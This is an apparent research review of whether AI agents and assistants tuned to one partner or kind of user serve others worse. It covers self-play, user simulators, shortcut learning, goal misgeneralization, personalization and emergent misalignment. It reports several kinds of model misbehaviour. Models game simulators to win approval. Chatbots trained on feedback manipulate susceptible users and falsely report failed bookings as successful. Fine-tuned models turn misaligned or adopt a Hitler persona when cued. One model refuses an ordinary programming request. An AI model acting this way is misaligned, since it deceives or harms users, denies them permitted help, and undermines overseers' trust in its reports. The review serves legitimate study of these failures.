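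GPT-6 Astra's results in Test-Time Wide suggest that agents can still specialise somewhat despite the warning. The program it wrote in a single pass scored 190 with copies of itself (self-play) and 185 with unfamiliar partners (cross-play). After refinement against copies, its self-play score rose to 214, while its cross-play score fell to 177, a drop within the margin of error. Refinement usually improved cross-play, raising scores above those of single-pass programs in 25 of 30 cases across three models and ten games.

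GPT-6 Astra's single-pass programs beat the best earlier training method in nine of the ten games, which is also encouraging for an assistant that can't practise beforehand. The improvement since the tests by Hayler and colleagues therefore seems to come partly from better models, not only from practice. The evidence would be more convincing if the models had chosen their moves during the game.

### When self-play does no harm

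Self-play doesn't always make an agent dependent on its partner. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) studied a game in which drones chase moving targets and observers help to find them. They trained agents with independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), in which each agent learns separately and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The agents averaged 125 points with the teammates they had trained with, and 129 when the researchers replaced a teammate with one that had learned by a different method.

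They also trained agents with a rotating set of partners. Those agents averaged 175 with the unfamiliar teammate, but scores varied so much that the difference from 129 was not statistically significant. The same variation weakens the main result. The standard deviations were 142 and 154, larger than the averages, so the test could have missed a moderate loss. The researchers also replaced only one team member at a time, a milder change than giving an agent an entirely new partner.

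LeRoy and Kolb think that IPPO makes it hard for agents to settle into a private code, because their teammates keep changing as they learn. This can't be the whole explanation, since IPPO agents do develop such codes in other games. In the figures that Chirra and colleagues collected, IPPO agents' scores fell from 7.5 in self-play to 1.6 in cross-play in nine-card Yokai, and from 24.5 to 15.6 in two-player Hanabi. In three-player Hanabi, though, they scored 24.7 in self-play and 24.6 in cross-play.

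How well agents play with new partners probably depends heavily on the game. When an observer in LeRoy and Kolb's game spots a target, nearby drones can see it automatically, so they don't need a code. Agents in the easy Overcooked kitchens may not need one either, because there are few good ways to play and separately trained agents tend to find the same one. By this reasoning, the manager's assistant should have little trouble when a colleague asks it to find a free room. It is more likely to go wrong on tasks where she and the assistant have come to rely on signals nobody else would recognise.

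### Strangers from outside the family

Most cross-play tests pair agents that learned by the same method, which can make an agent look more adaptable than it is. Chirra and colleagues tested a version of IPPO that encourages more random exploration. Its Hanabi agents scored 24.5 in self-play and 24.4 with separately trained agents of the same kind, but only 11.6 with bots trained on records of human games and 4.4 with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions human players use.

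Coding agents were weaker players but played much better with unfamiliar partners. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 20 in both self-play and cross-play, and 14.9 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Although it had never played with the bot before, a written guide to the bot's conventions raised its score to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot gets with a copy of itself.

The researchers then trained a neural network by self-play while also rewarding it for choosing the same moves as a coding agent's program. These agents scored about 24 with one another and almost 22 with Will-Hanabi. In this game at least, an agent could fit its training partner closely and still work with outsiders, as long as training steered it towards conventions the outsiders already used.

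A written guide does not always help. With bots trained on human games, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 19.3 without the guide and 18.2 with it. The guide describes one group's conventions, and those bots may not follow them closely. Models are also better at recalling the conventions than applying them. In a quiz, four models earned between 83% and 89% of the points for recall, but only 42% to 75% for using the conventions in worked examples. The self-play score of GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest model that Chirra and colleagues tested, fell from 13.8 without the guide to 1.5 with it. A note explaining what the team means by a thumbs-up could help the manager's assistant, but she would need to check that it can follow the note and that her colleagues use the sign that way.

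## Whether an assistant trained on one kind of user serves others worse

Developers train assistants much as researchers train game players, by letting them practise with a simulated partner. Several research teams have tuned an assistant's weights to one kind of user and then tested it with another. None tuned it to a single named person, and only one user wrote to it at a time. Their results therefore apply more directly to the manager handing her assistant to a colleague than to her using it in a team chat.

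### Learning from a simulated user

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, describe a training conversation as two alternating steps:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ), then xₜ₊₁ ~ u(· | c, Hₜ, yₜ).

The assistant π writes a reply yₜ based on the conversation so far, Hₜ. The simulator u, which is also given the task c, then writes the user's next message. Training changes π to raise the average score of their conversations, while u stays fixed. π therefore gets no practice with user behavior that u never produces.

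In Suh and colleagues' version, the simulator gets a short description of what the user wants, which the assistant can't see. The two exchange up to five messages each. Two other language models, which do see the description, then rate the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. For each task, the system generates five conversations and compares their scores, and training makes the replies in the higher-scoring conversations more likely. One training run takes about 100,000 conversations.

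A predictable user makes this comparison less informative. Suppose a simulated manager always gives a meeting's date in a full sentence when asked. A clear question and a clumsy one then get the same answer and much the same score, so training does little to favour the clear one. The assistant also never meets a user who replies "just pick one" or gives up. The role-playing simulators in this experiment almost never ended a conversation, whereas a simulator trained on human messages usually stopped at the right point.

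An assistant can also learn to exploit its simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points out that simulators often agree with an assistant's mistakes, so training can reward winning approval instead of doing the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) uses the term "user-simulator hacking" for agents that specialise in one simulator's language patterns. To counter this, it makes the simulator's choice of words more random, though random wording isn't the same as human behaviour.

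### An experiment that changes only the user

Suh and colleagues started with one small model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and trained it separately with each of four simulated users. The judges, the scoring instructions and the training method stayed the same. They also built all four simulators from the same larger model:

- The plain role-play user is a model with a prompt telling it to act like a person who wants help.
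- The real-opening user works the same way, except that its first message comes from a real conversation.
- The persona user also starts with a real message, then adopts a manner such as impatience, careless typing or a habit of wandering off the subject.
- The human-derived user is a model trained further on what people wrote in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models.

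A fifth user, made the same way from later WildChat conversations, appeared only in the tests. The table shows the judges' average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Each column is an assistant, and each row is the user it talked to.

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with human-derived user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
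| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Human-derived | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Human-derived, later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Every trained assistant scores at least 11.9 points higher than the untrained one with every user, so no result in this table counts as collapse. But the user an assistant trains with matters a good deal. When tested with the human-derived user, the assistant trained on plain role-play scores 9.6 points lower than the one trained on human-derived messages.

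The first row is more surprising. In Cat and Dog, specialising helped with the training partner. Here, the assistant trained with the plain role-play user has no advantage even with that user. It scores 88.5, practically the same as the 88.7 scored by the assistant trained with the human-derived user.

### How much of the drop comes from the training

The table has all four scores needed for a difference in differences. The old setting is the plain role-play user, and the new one is the human-derived user.

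| | With plain role-play user | With human-derived user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | −15.6 |
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | −7.6 |
| Difference in differences | | | −8.0 |

The human-derived user withholds information and writes ambiguously, which lowers even the untrained assistant's score by 7.6 points, about half of the trained assistant's drop. The other 8.0 points of that drop are the excess loss associated with the training. With the change of user, the trained assistant's lead over the untrained one shrinks by 40%, from 20.0 points to 12.0. An excess loss of at least 20 points would have eliminated the lead.

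Drops of this size can also occur in agents that weren't tuned to a particular simulator. Phan and colleagues found that a GPT-5.5 agent, which they had not trained further, succeeded in 63.6% of its tasks with real users and 82% to 84% when frontier models played the user.

The assistant trained with the human-derived user shows essentially no excess loss. When it moves from its training partner to the user built from later data, its score rises by 0.3 points and the untrained assistant's by 0.2, which gives a measure of +0.1. This is an easy test because the two users are similar. The plain role-play user is a bigger change. With that user, the trained assistant gains 6.2 points and the untrained assistant gains 7.6, which gives a measure of −1.4, but the trained assistant, at 88.7, has less room to improve.

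Suh and colleagues warn that scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because cooperative users lead the judges to give higher marks. They therefore compare assistants only within a row. The subtraction avoids part of this problem because it compares two leads, 20.0 and 12.0, each from a single row. It still depends on a point of lead being worth the same with both users.

One way to check that assumption is to measure how much of the gap between the untrained assistant's score and 100 the training closes. Training with the plain role-play user closes 63% of the gap with that same user (20.0 of 31.5 points) and 31% with the human-derived user (12.0 of 39.1). Training with the human-derived user closes 55% with that same user and 64% with the plain role-play user. The loss from role-play training therefore appears on this scale too, while the small loss of 1.4 points from human-derived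 training disappears.

Another weakness is that Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only once. The margins of error on the scores are at most 0.4 points, but they don't include differences between training runs, which were large in the games. A second set of assistants, which started from a model half the size, ranked in the same order on a separate test, which gives the result some support.

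### Why the gap widens over a conversation

Suh and colleagues also compared scores across conversation lengths. With the real-opening user, the assistant trained with that user scored lower than the one trained with the human-derived user, by about the same amount at every length. With the human-derived user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the scores of the one trained with the real-opening user fell faster.

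Suppose that an assistant's replies are worth 9 out of 10 while a conversation resembles its training and 7 once it doesn't. Suppose also that each new message from a person has a one-in-three chance of taking the conversation somewhere unfamiliar, from which it never returns. The expected score at turn t is

7 + 2 × (2/3)ᵗ⁻¹,

which is 9 at the first turn, 7.9 at the third and 7.4 at the fifth. Another assistant that has practised with such messages might score 9 throughout. The two would look identical in a test of one reply, yet differ by 1.6 points at the fifth. (These numbers are invented.) With a role-playing user, the chance of leaving familiar ground is close to zero, so the gap has no reason to grow.

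Task difficulty may also contribute to the lower scores in long conversations. The human-derived user can leave early, so the conversations that last five turns may be the ones with difficult tasks. That would lower both assistants' scores, though it could also expose weaknesses that easy tasks hide.

A good first reply is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will serve the manager's colleague well. He might ask for a draft, get a decent one, then write "no, less like that" and get a worse one.

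### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The conversation continued from the chosen reply.

The assistant trained on plain role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). It had led by 20 points with its simulated user, but here it had no clear lead. The assistant trained with the human-derived user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained on role-play. People often described the role-play-trained assistant's writing as stiff and full of bullet points, although some liked its thoroughness.

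These percentages are on a different scale from the judges' scores, so they can't be used in the same subtraction. They can be used to check directly for collapse, because the trained and untrained assistants were tested with the same people. The result shows no difference between the two, but the interval is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm from training.

The choice of writing tasks may have made the training look less useful than it is. On WildBench, a test in which language models judge replies to 1,024 real conversations, the assistant trained on role-play had a small but real advantage over the untrained one, winning 55.4% of their comparisons. Its disadvantage against the assistant trained with the human-derived user was largest in creative writing, where the share of the test's requirements it met was 12.9 percentage points lower. The two did not clearly differ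 in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that when a task has a correct answer, success depends mainly on solving the problem and less on handling the user.

The side-by-side method could have had the opposite effect. When someone rejects a bad reply, it disappears from the conversation, and the assistant that wrote it continues from the other assistant's better reply. The first assistant therefore avoids some of the consequences of its mistakes, which a person using it alone would have to deal with.

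### What the role-playing users lacked

The human-derived user differs from the plain role-play user in at least two ways. It writes more like a person, and it probably behaves in more varied ways because it has learned from many people. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of realism and variety, which matters for a personalized agent because its owner is a real person, but only one.

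The persona user adds variety without much more human data, so it partly tests the effect of variety. The assistant trained with it did better on WildBench than the other two assistants trained on role-play, which suggests that variety helps. Its difference in differences is only −1.3 with the human-derived user but −5.0 with the user built from later data, so some of the problem remains.

When Suh and colleagues used stronger models to role-play the persona user, the resulting assistants did not improve significantly. A stronger model may write more fluently without behaving more like a typical user. A larger human-derived user did produce a better assistant, which won 75.0% of its WildBench comparisons with the untrained model, up from 68.4%.

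They also trained an assistant without a simulator, by showing it real conversations and scoring only its next reply. It beat all three assistants that had practised whole conversations with unrealistic, role-played users, and roughly tied with the one trained with the human-derived user. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also scores a single reply to a real conversation.

Training with more difficult users doesn't always solve the problem either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studied agents whose users leave out information that the task requires. None of the training schedules it tested served these users better than training with users who explained themselves well. If a user never supplies a necessary fact, the agent can fail whether it asks a good question or a bad one, so it may learn very little from the score.

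### Training that carried over

In other experiments, agents coped well with users they hadn't trained with. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an agent controlled a robot that fetched and moved household objects. It trained with a simulated user, played by Gemini 3 Flash, who gave vague instructions such as "Can you help me move a book?" and answered questions about which book. On 50 tasks in a virtual home, the agent succeeded 29 times with the simulated user and 27 with a human.

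The human's replies averaged 4.3 words, compared with 30.2 for the simulated user. The additional failures mostly occurred when a short answer didn't distinguish the right object from similar ones. Before training, the same model had succeeded in only 1.5% of such tasks with the simulated user. Mi and colleagues give no score for the untrained model with the human, but it would have had to do far better than it did with the simulated user to match the trained model's 27 out of 50.

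The small difference between 27 and 29 doesn't show that changing the user is harmless. Treating the two sets of attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 15. The user's role was also narrow. "The white one" can be all the information the robot needs, but someone revising a personal statement may not know what they want until they see a draft.

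Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained an agent to adapt to different users. They made the instructions for software engineering and web research tasks vague, then let the agent question a simulated user who had the full instructions. The agent earned points for solving the task, lost points for questions that took the user effort to answer, and gained or lost points depending on whether it followed the user's preferences. It trained with 12 kinds of user, including one who wanted multiple-choice questions and one who wanted no questions. The researchers kept eight other preferences for testing.

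The agent followed these new preferences better after training. Most were formatting rules, such as writing questions in Italian, in capital letters or without commas. Following such rules is easier than working out what a colleague means by a thumbs-up, so the result shows that the agent learned to respect stated preferences, but not that it can understand unfamiliar people.

The trained agent also kept most of its ability when other models played the user. On the software tasks, it scored 89.3 for following preferences with GPT-5 Nano, the model it had trained with, and between 83.3 and 95.9 with four others. Sun and colleagues didn't report the untrained agent's scores with those four models, so it's unclear how much these results reflect training and how much they reflect how easy each model is to work with.

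Their test with people had 33 programmers work with three agents on 100 software tasks. The programmers gave the trained agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for its untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5. Practice with a role-playing user seems to have helped the agent, whereas Suh and colleagues didn't find this benefit in their own test with people. The difference could come from the larger model, the variety of preferences or the direct reward for considerate questions, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

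Even this agent carried over some unhelpful habits. It asked people more hard-to-answer questions than the untrained agent did, although such questions had stayed rare in training. Some participants complained that it got stuck in a loop when they couldn't supply a detail. It may have overgeneralized from training with a user who had the complete instructions at hand.

Sun and colleagues also found that rewarding an agent only for success at the task made it worse at following preferences than its untrained version. Its score for following them fell from 69.1 to 57.4 in software engineering and from 64.8 to 48.2 in web research. A change of user doesn't explain the drop, because the averages include the 12 preferences from training as well as the eight new ones. The training gave the agent no credit for doing what users asked, and it gradually did so less.

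Phan and colleagues tested agents with a wider range of unfamiliar users. They trained a user simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations, including some in which people reported what they were thinking. They also trained it to imitate difficult users, such as those who judge an answer by a standard they never mentioned or add requirements late. One agent then trained with MIMESIS playing the user, and another with GPT-5.5 in that role. The researchers tested both agents in eight environments with nine other simulated users.

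The agent trained with MIMESIS outscored the other agent with all nine test users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Adding a coaching model, which turned the simulated user's private thoughts into advice during training, raised the average to 31.1. All nine test users were models, so this is evidence of transfer between simulators, not to people.

The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored about the same with all nine users, from 24.5 to 27.6. It did no better with GPT-5.6, a close relative of its training partner, than with some small models built to imitate people. If it had picked up that model family's habits, it should have done best with GPT-5.6. Instead, it seems to have learned less from its training in general, much like the assistants trained on role-play in the experiment by Suh and colleagues.

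### Collapse or a lost benefit

Most of this evidence suggests that an assistant trained on one kind of user loses some or all of the benefit of that training with others. In the worked comparison, which used simulated users, an assistant trained on role-play lost up to two fifths of its advantage but still did much better than its untrained version. The advantage disappeared in a set of writing tasks judged by people, though a small one remained on WildBench, where language models were the judges. The only clear drop below the untrained level came from training with a reward that ignored what users wanted.

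This partly supports the view that tuning creates habits. As that view predicts, the difference in differences with a single new user is negative, but the effect is milder than in the kitchens where self-play agents scored less than cooks who stood still. One likely reason is that much of what makes a reply helpful, such as clear writing, is useful to nearly any reader, whereas an onion placed on the middle counter means something only to a cook who knows the signal.

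The manager's assistant could still do worse than Suh and colleagues' assistants did. Theirs learned from about 100,000 conversations with a generic user, so most of what they learned could suit other people too. Months with one manager would teach an assistant many things that are true only of her. None of these experiments tested this, which would require training an assistant on one real person's messages and then comparing it with its untrained version when somebody else takes over.

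## Whether narrow training teaches shortcuts that fail elsewhere

An assistant trained only on the manager's messages could easily learn shortcuts, because much about those messages never varies. Researchers found the same problem in image classifiers years before anyone tuned a language model to one person.

### Rules that fit by accident

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use the shapes' positions rather than their appearance.

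At least three rules for telling stars from moons fit the training pictures perfectly: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Only pictures for which the rules give different answers, such as a star where a moon used to be, can distinguish between them. More pictures of the original kind would fit all three rules too, however many were added.

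Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly with scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the scans, and used how common pneumonia was at each as a shortcut. Such a shortcut can look accurate. To take invented figures, suppose that 80% of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia and 10% of those from another, with equal numbers from both. A program that answers "pneumonia" for every scan from the first hospital and "healthy" for every scan from the second is right 85% of the time without examining the lungs, but it has no basis for judging scans from a third hospital.

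Larger datasets don't necessarily help, because they often contain the same regularities. For example, collecting ten years of the manager's messages wouldn't add any from other people.

### When the skill survives and the aim doesn't

Relying on a shortcut can lead a classifier to give wrong labels and an agent to pursue the wrong goal skilfully. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that earn rewards for one objective and then behave in a new setting as if they were pursuing another. In training, the same behaviour satisfies both objectives, so the rewards can't distinguish them.

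One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the hazards and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin.

In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was placed at random, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and seems to have collected most of its coins by happening to run into them. Counting coins would partly hide this failure, because the 59.13% could be mistaken for a half-learned skill.

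Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong rules from the same training.

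To tell a wrong aim from a lost skill, the researchers compared whether an agent's path was better explained by a goal or by a fixed set of moves. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when it started somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings, but the distinction is useful for the manager's assistant. If the assistant sends her colleague gibberish, it has lost a skill, but if it neatly clears his calendar before ten, it is overreaching, much like an agent following a memory note that doesn't record the circumstance it applied to.

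In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more reliably. Even so few levels could affect what an agent learns. If an agent that always runs right happens to hit half of the randomly placed coins, it misses the coin in only 1% of its training levels, but in those levels it would get more reward by looking for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could later find it anywhere.

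Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. By analogy, including some messages from colleagues in training might teach the manager's assistant to check who is writing, but we can't tell from these experiments how many it would need.

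### Shortcuts in language models

Language models learn from far more varied material than game agents do, but they pick up shortcuts too. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these shortcuts to how developers assemble the later stages of training from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Such a dataset may contain many examples of correcting a mistaken user but few where no correction is needed. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

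The researchers found these errors with an automated search, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often people encounter them in normal use. The errors don't seem to depend on exact wording. When the researchers reworded prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 replies to each version, the failure rate generally stayed in the tens of percent. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may not have these shortcuts or may have different ones.

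Users' reactions can also teach shortcuts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chat model to earn "Love" reactions. The model began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", which had been common in earlier messages that earned the reaction. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version. An assistant that learns from the manager's reactions could likewise start repeating the sign-off from an email she liked, even if she liked the email for other reasons.

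### The cost of fitting one person's preferences

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, studied models fitted to individual users. These were reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train an assistant. If r is the score and x the prompt, the probability that a user prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

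where σ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts r so that the answers the user chose get higher scores, but the data don't record why the user chose them. If the manager always picks the shorter of two emails, a model could learn to reward brevity in safety instructions too.

To look for side effects, the researchers took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and fitted it to individual users. They then ran it on RewardBench, a general test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. They did this with three datasets:

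| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Users | Comparisons on which users disagreed | Safety and reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Synthetic users with set tastes in expertise, detail and style | 6 | 100% | Fell substantially |
| Personal-LLM | Existing reward models standing in for users | 8 | 87% | Fell substantially |
| TL;DR | People comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 5 | 49% | Largely stable |

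The losses, which Dong and colleagues call a "personalization tax", reached 20%. A loss on this test counts as collapse because each fitted model is compared with itself before fitting. But a reward model only scores answers. The researchers didn't use the fitted models to train assistants, so the losses might be larger or smaller in an agent trained with those models.

They attribute the difference between datasets to how much users disagree. When users want much the same thing, fitting a model to one of them changes little. That is plausible, but TL;DR is also the only one of the three datasets with human preferences, which are less consistent than synthetic ones, and the only one limited to summaries. With three datasets, it's hard to tell which of these differences protected the model.

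RewardBench changes only the task, but another of their tests changes the user, which is closer to a manager handing her assistant to a colleague. For each new user in Personal-LLM, the researchers found the existing user with the most similar preferences and applied that person's reward model. It predicted the new user's choices only marginally better than a model trained on everyone's preferences combined. The borrowed model did no harm on average, but nearly all the benefit of personal tuning was gone. The researchers had also chosen the closest match available, whereas a colleague who inherits the manager's assistant may be much less like her.

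### Lost safeguards or lost ability

Some earlier research suggested that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples are harmless. To look for the cause, Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from the internal activity of Llama-2-chat-7B. After they fine-tuned the model with an adapter, the same classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. They conclude that the adapter disturbed the features that normally lead the model to refuse.

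A broader set of experiments gave mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then less common again, so testing only after the first pass would have made the fine-tuning look more harmful. After five passes, both models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before fine-tuning, the smallest model was less safe, and one with 4 billion parameters was safer.

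Some of the apparent harm came from mislabelled replies. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered dangerous requests with a single letter or word. An automated judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though an answer like "B" contains no dangerous information. The narrow training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation, and the labels wrongly recorded this as a loss of safety. The two problems have different remedies, so an overseer would need to read some of the replies to tell which had occurred.

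### Broad effects of narrow training

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training did not cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The effect is stronger when a conversation resembles the training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4o's share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions contained hints of a coding task. They then tested whether common remedies remove the problem or only confine it to conversations that resemble the training.

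One remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones, but the model can still give misaligned answers when a prompt touches on the topic of the bad examples. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, and when they mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

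Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The share rose to 22.3% when the model was instructed to format its answers like code. GPT-4o without this training gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction, so the instruction alone can't explain the increase.

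Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, a model that had learned from insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when it was given the coding instruction. Dubiński and colleagues think fine-tuning both shifts a model's behaviour in general and teaches it behaviour tied to particular cues. The remedies remove most of the general shift but leave some of the behaviour tied to cues.

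Unlike the CoinRun agent, which went wrong when the new setting no longer matched its training, these models go wrong when something in a new setting resembles their training. An assistant that learned a bad habit while dealing with the manager's supplier could behave well in the team chat for weeks, then fall back into the habit when a colleague mentions the supplier.

It can be hard to predict which cues will trigger a trained behavior. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. To stop the persona from spreading, they added an instruction that made it seem acceptable in training: "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This usually kept the persona from appearing when they later used the same format without the instruction. But it often returned when they told the model the opposite,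 "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in the random seed of their training run claimed to be Hitler between 0% and 90% of the time.

Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as stable as the first results suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples appeared to reverse it almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when different judges score identical answers. Exact percentages are therefore less reliable than large differences within one experiment.

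The effect also varies across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal responses to questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones would draw worse answers afterward. If that works for other kinds of tuning, it could help an overseer decide what to test before moving an agent to a new setting.

### When the behaviour depends on the person

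Most of these experiments changed the task, the topic or the wording of the prompt, but kept the user anonymous. They are good evidence that narrow tuning can affect behavior in a new setting, but weak evidence about how an agent behaves with a new user. A few studies do vary something about the user.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small model that answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt contained the name Michael, and none when it contained another name or no name. The model learned this only when its training also included ordinary examples from other users. The researchers' explanation is that in Michael's examples his name and the training task always occurred together, so the model couldn't connect the behaviour to the name until it saw the same task without his name.

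An owner would want this for a harmless preference. An assistant trained on messages from both the manager and her colleagues might learn that the ten o'clock rule applies only to her. But the same process can hide a harmful behaviour from everyone except one user, and Clarke and colleagues warn that checking each part of the training data separately could miss it. The cue is also just a name in the text, which doesn't prove who is writing, so a colleague who mentions the manager might set off behaviour meant for her.

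Training on users' approval can produce a more troubling kind of personalization. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some preferred to have their harmful behaviour encouraged, and background notes about each user's character hinted at which users these were. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

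The arithmetic of the rewards helps explain why such a small group is enough. Suppose that a share f of users reward a harmful reply with g extra points, while the others take away l points for it. If the model treats everyone alike, the harmful reply pays only when

fg > (1 − f)l.

If the fraction f of users who reward the harmful reply is 2%, giving that reply to everyone raises the average reward only if the gain g from each of those users is more than 49 times the loss l from each of the others. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can give the harmful reply only to those who reward it. Its average reward then rises by fg with no loss, however small f is. The majority's ratings therefore no longer discourage the harmful reply once the model can adapt to individuals.

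Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem when 2% of users were susceptible, because the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding general safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much. Filtering out bad conversations sometimes helped. But in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool always failed, the model trained with the filter learned to talk users out of booking instead of falsely telling them that their bookings had succeeded. The manager could teach her assistant to make similar false claims if she approves of messages that report success and rarely checks whether the meeting is in the calendar.

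The simulated users are the main weakness of this experiment, since the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. The model also met both kinds of user during training, so the experiment doesn't show how an assistant tuned to one owner would treat a stranger. Williams and colleagues expect that a separate adapter for each user would make the problem worse, but they didn't test this.

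Harmful behaviour also increased in their tests with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined the role of size more closely. They trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters in three settings adapted from the earlier study, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. To test whether a model was targeting susceptible users, they subtracted its harmfulness score with other users from its score with susceptible ones.

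Larger models targeted susceptible users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap), but more when a general chatbot gave advice about risky behaviour (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). The researchers link the reversal to the model's assigned role and the kind of hint available. In the therapy setting, background notes described the user as easily persuaded. In the other two, the model had to infer from how a user wrote what they wanted to hear, which larger models may do better. The models are small and old by current standards, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a more capable assistant will treat unfamiliar people more fairly.

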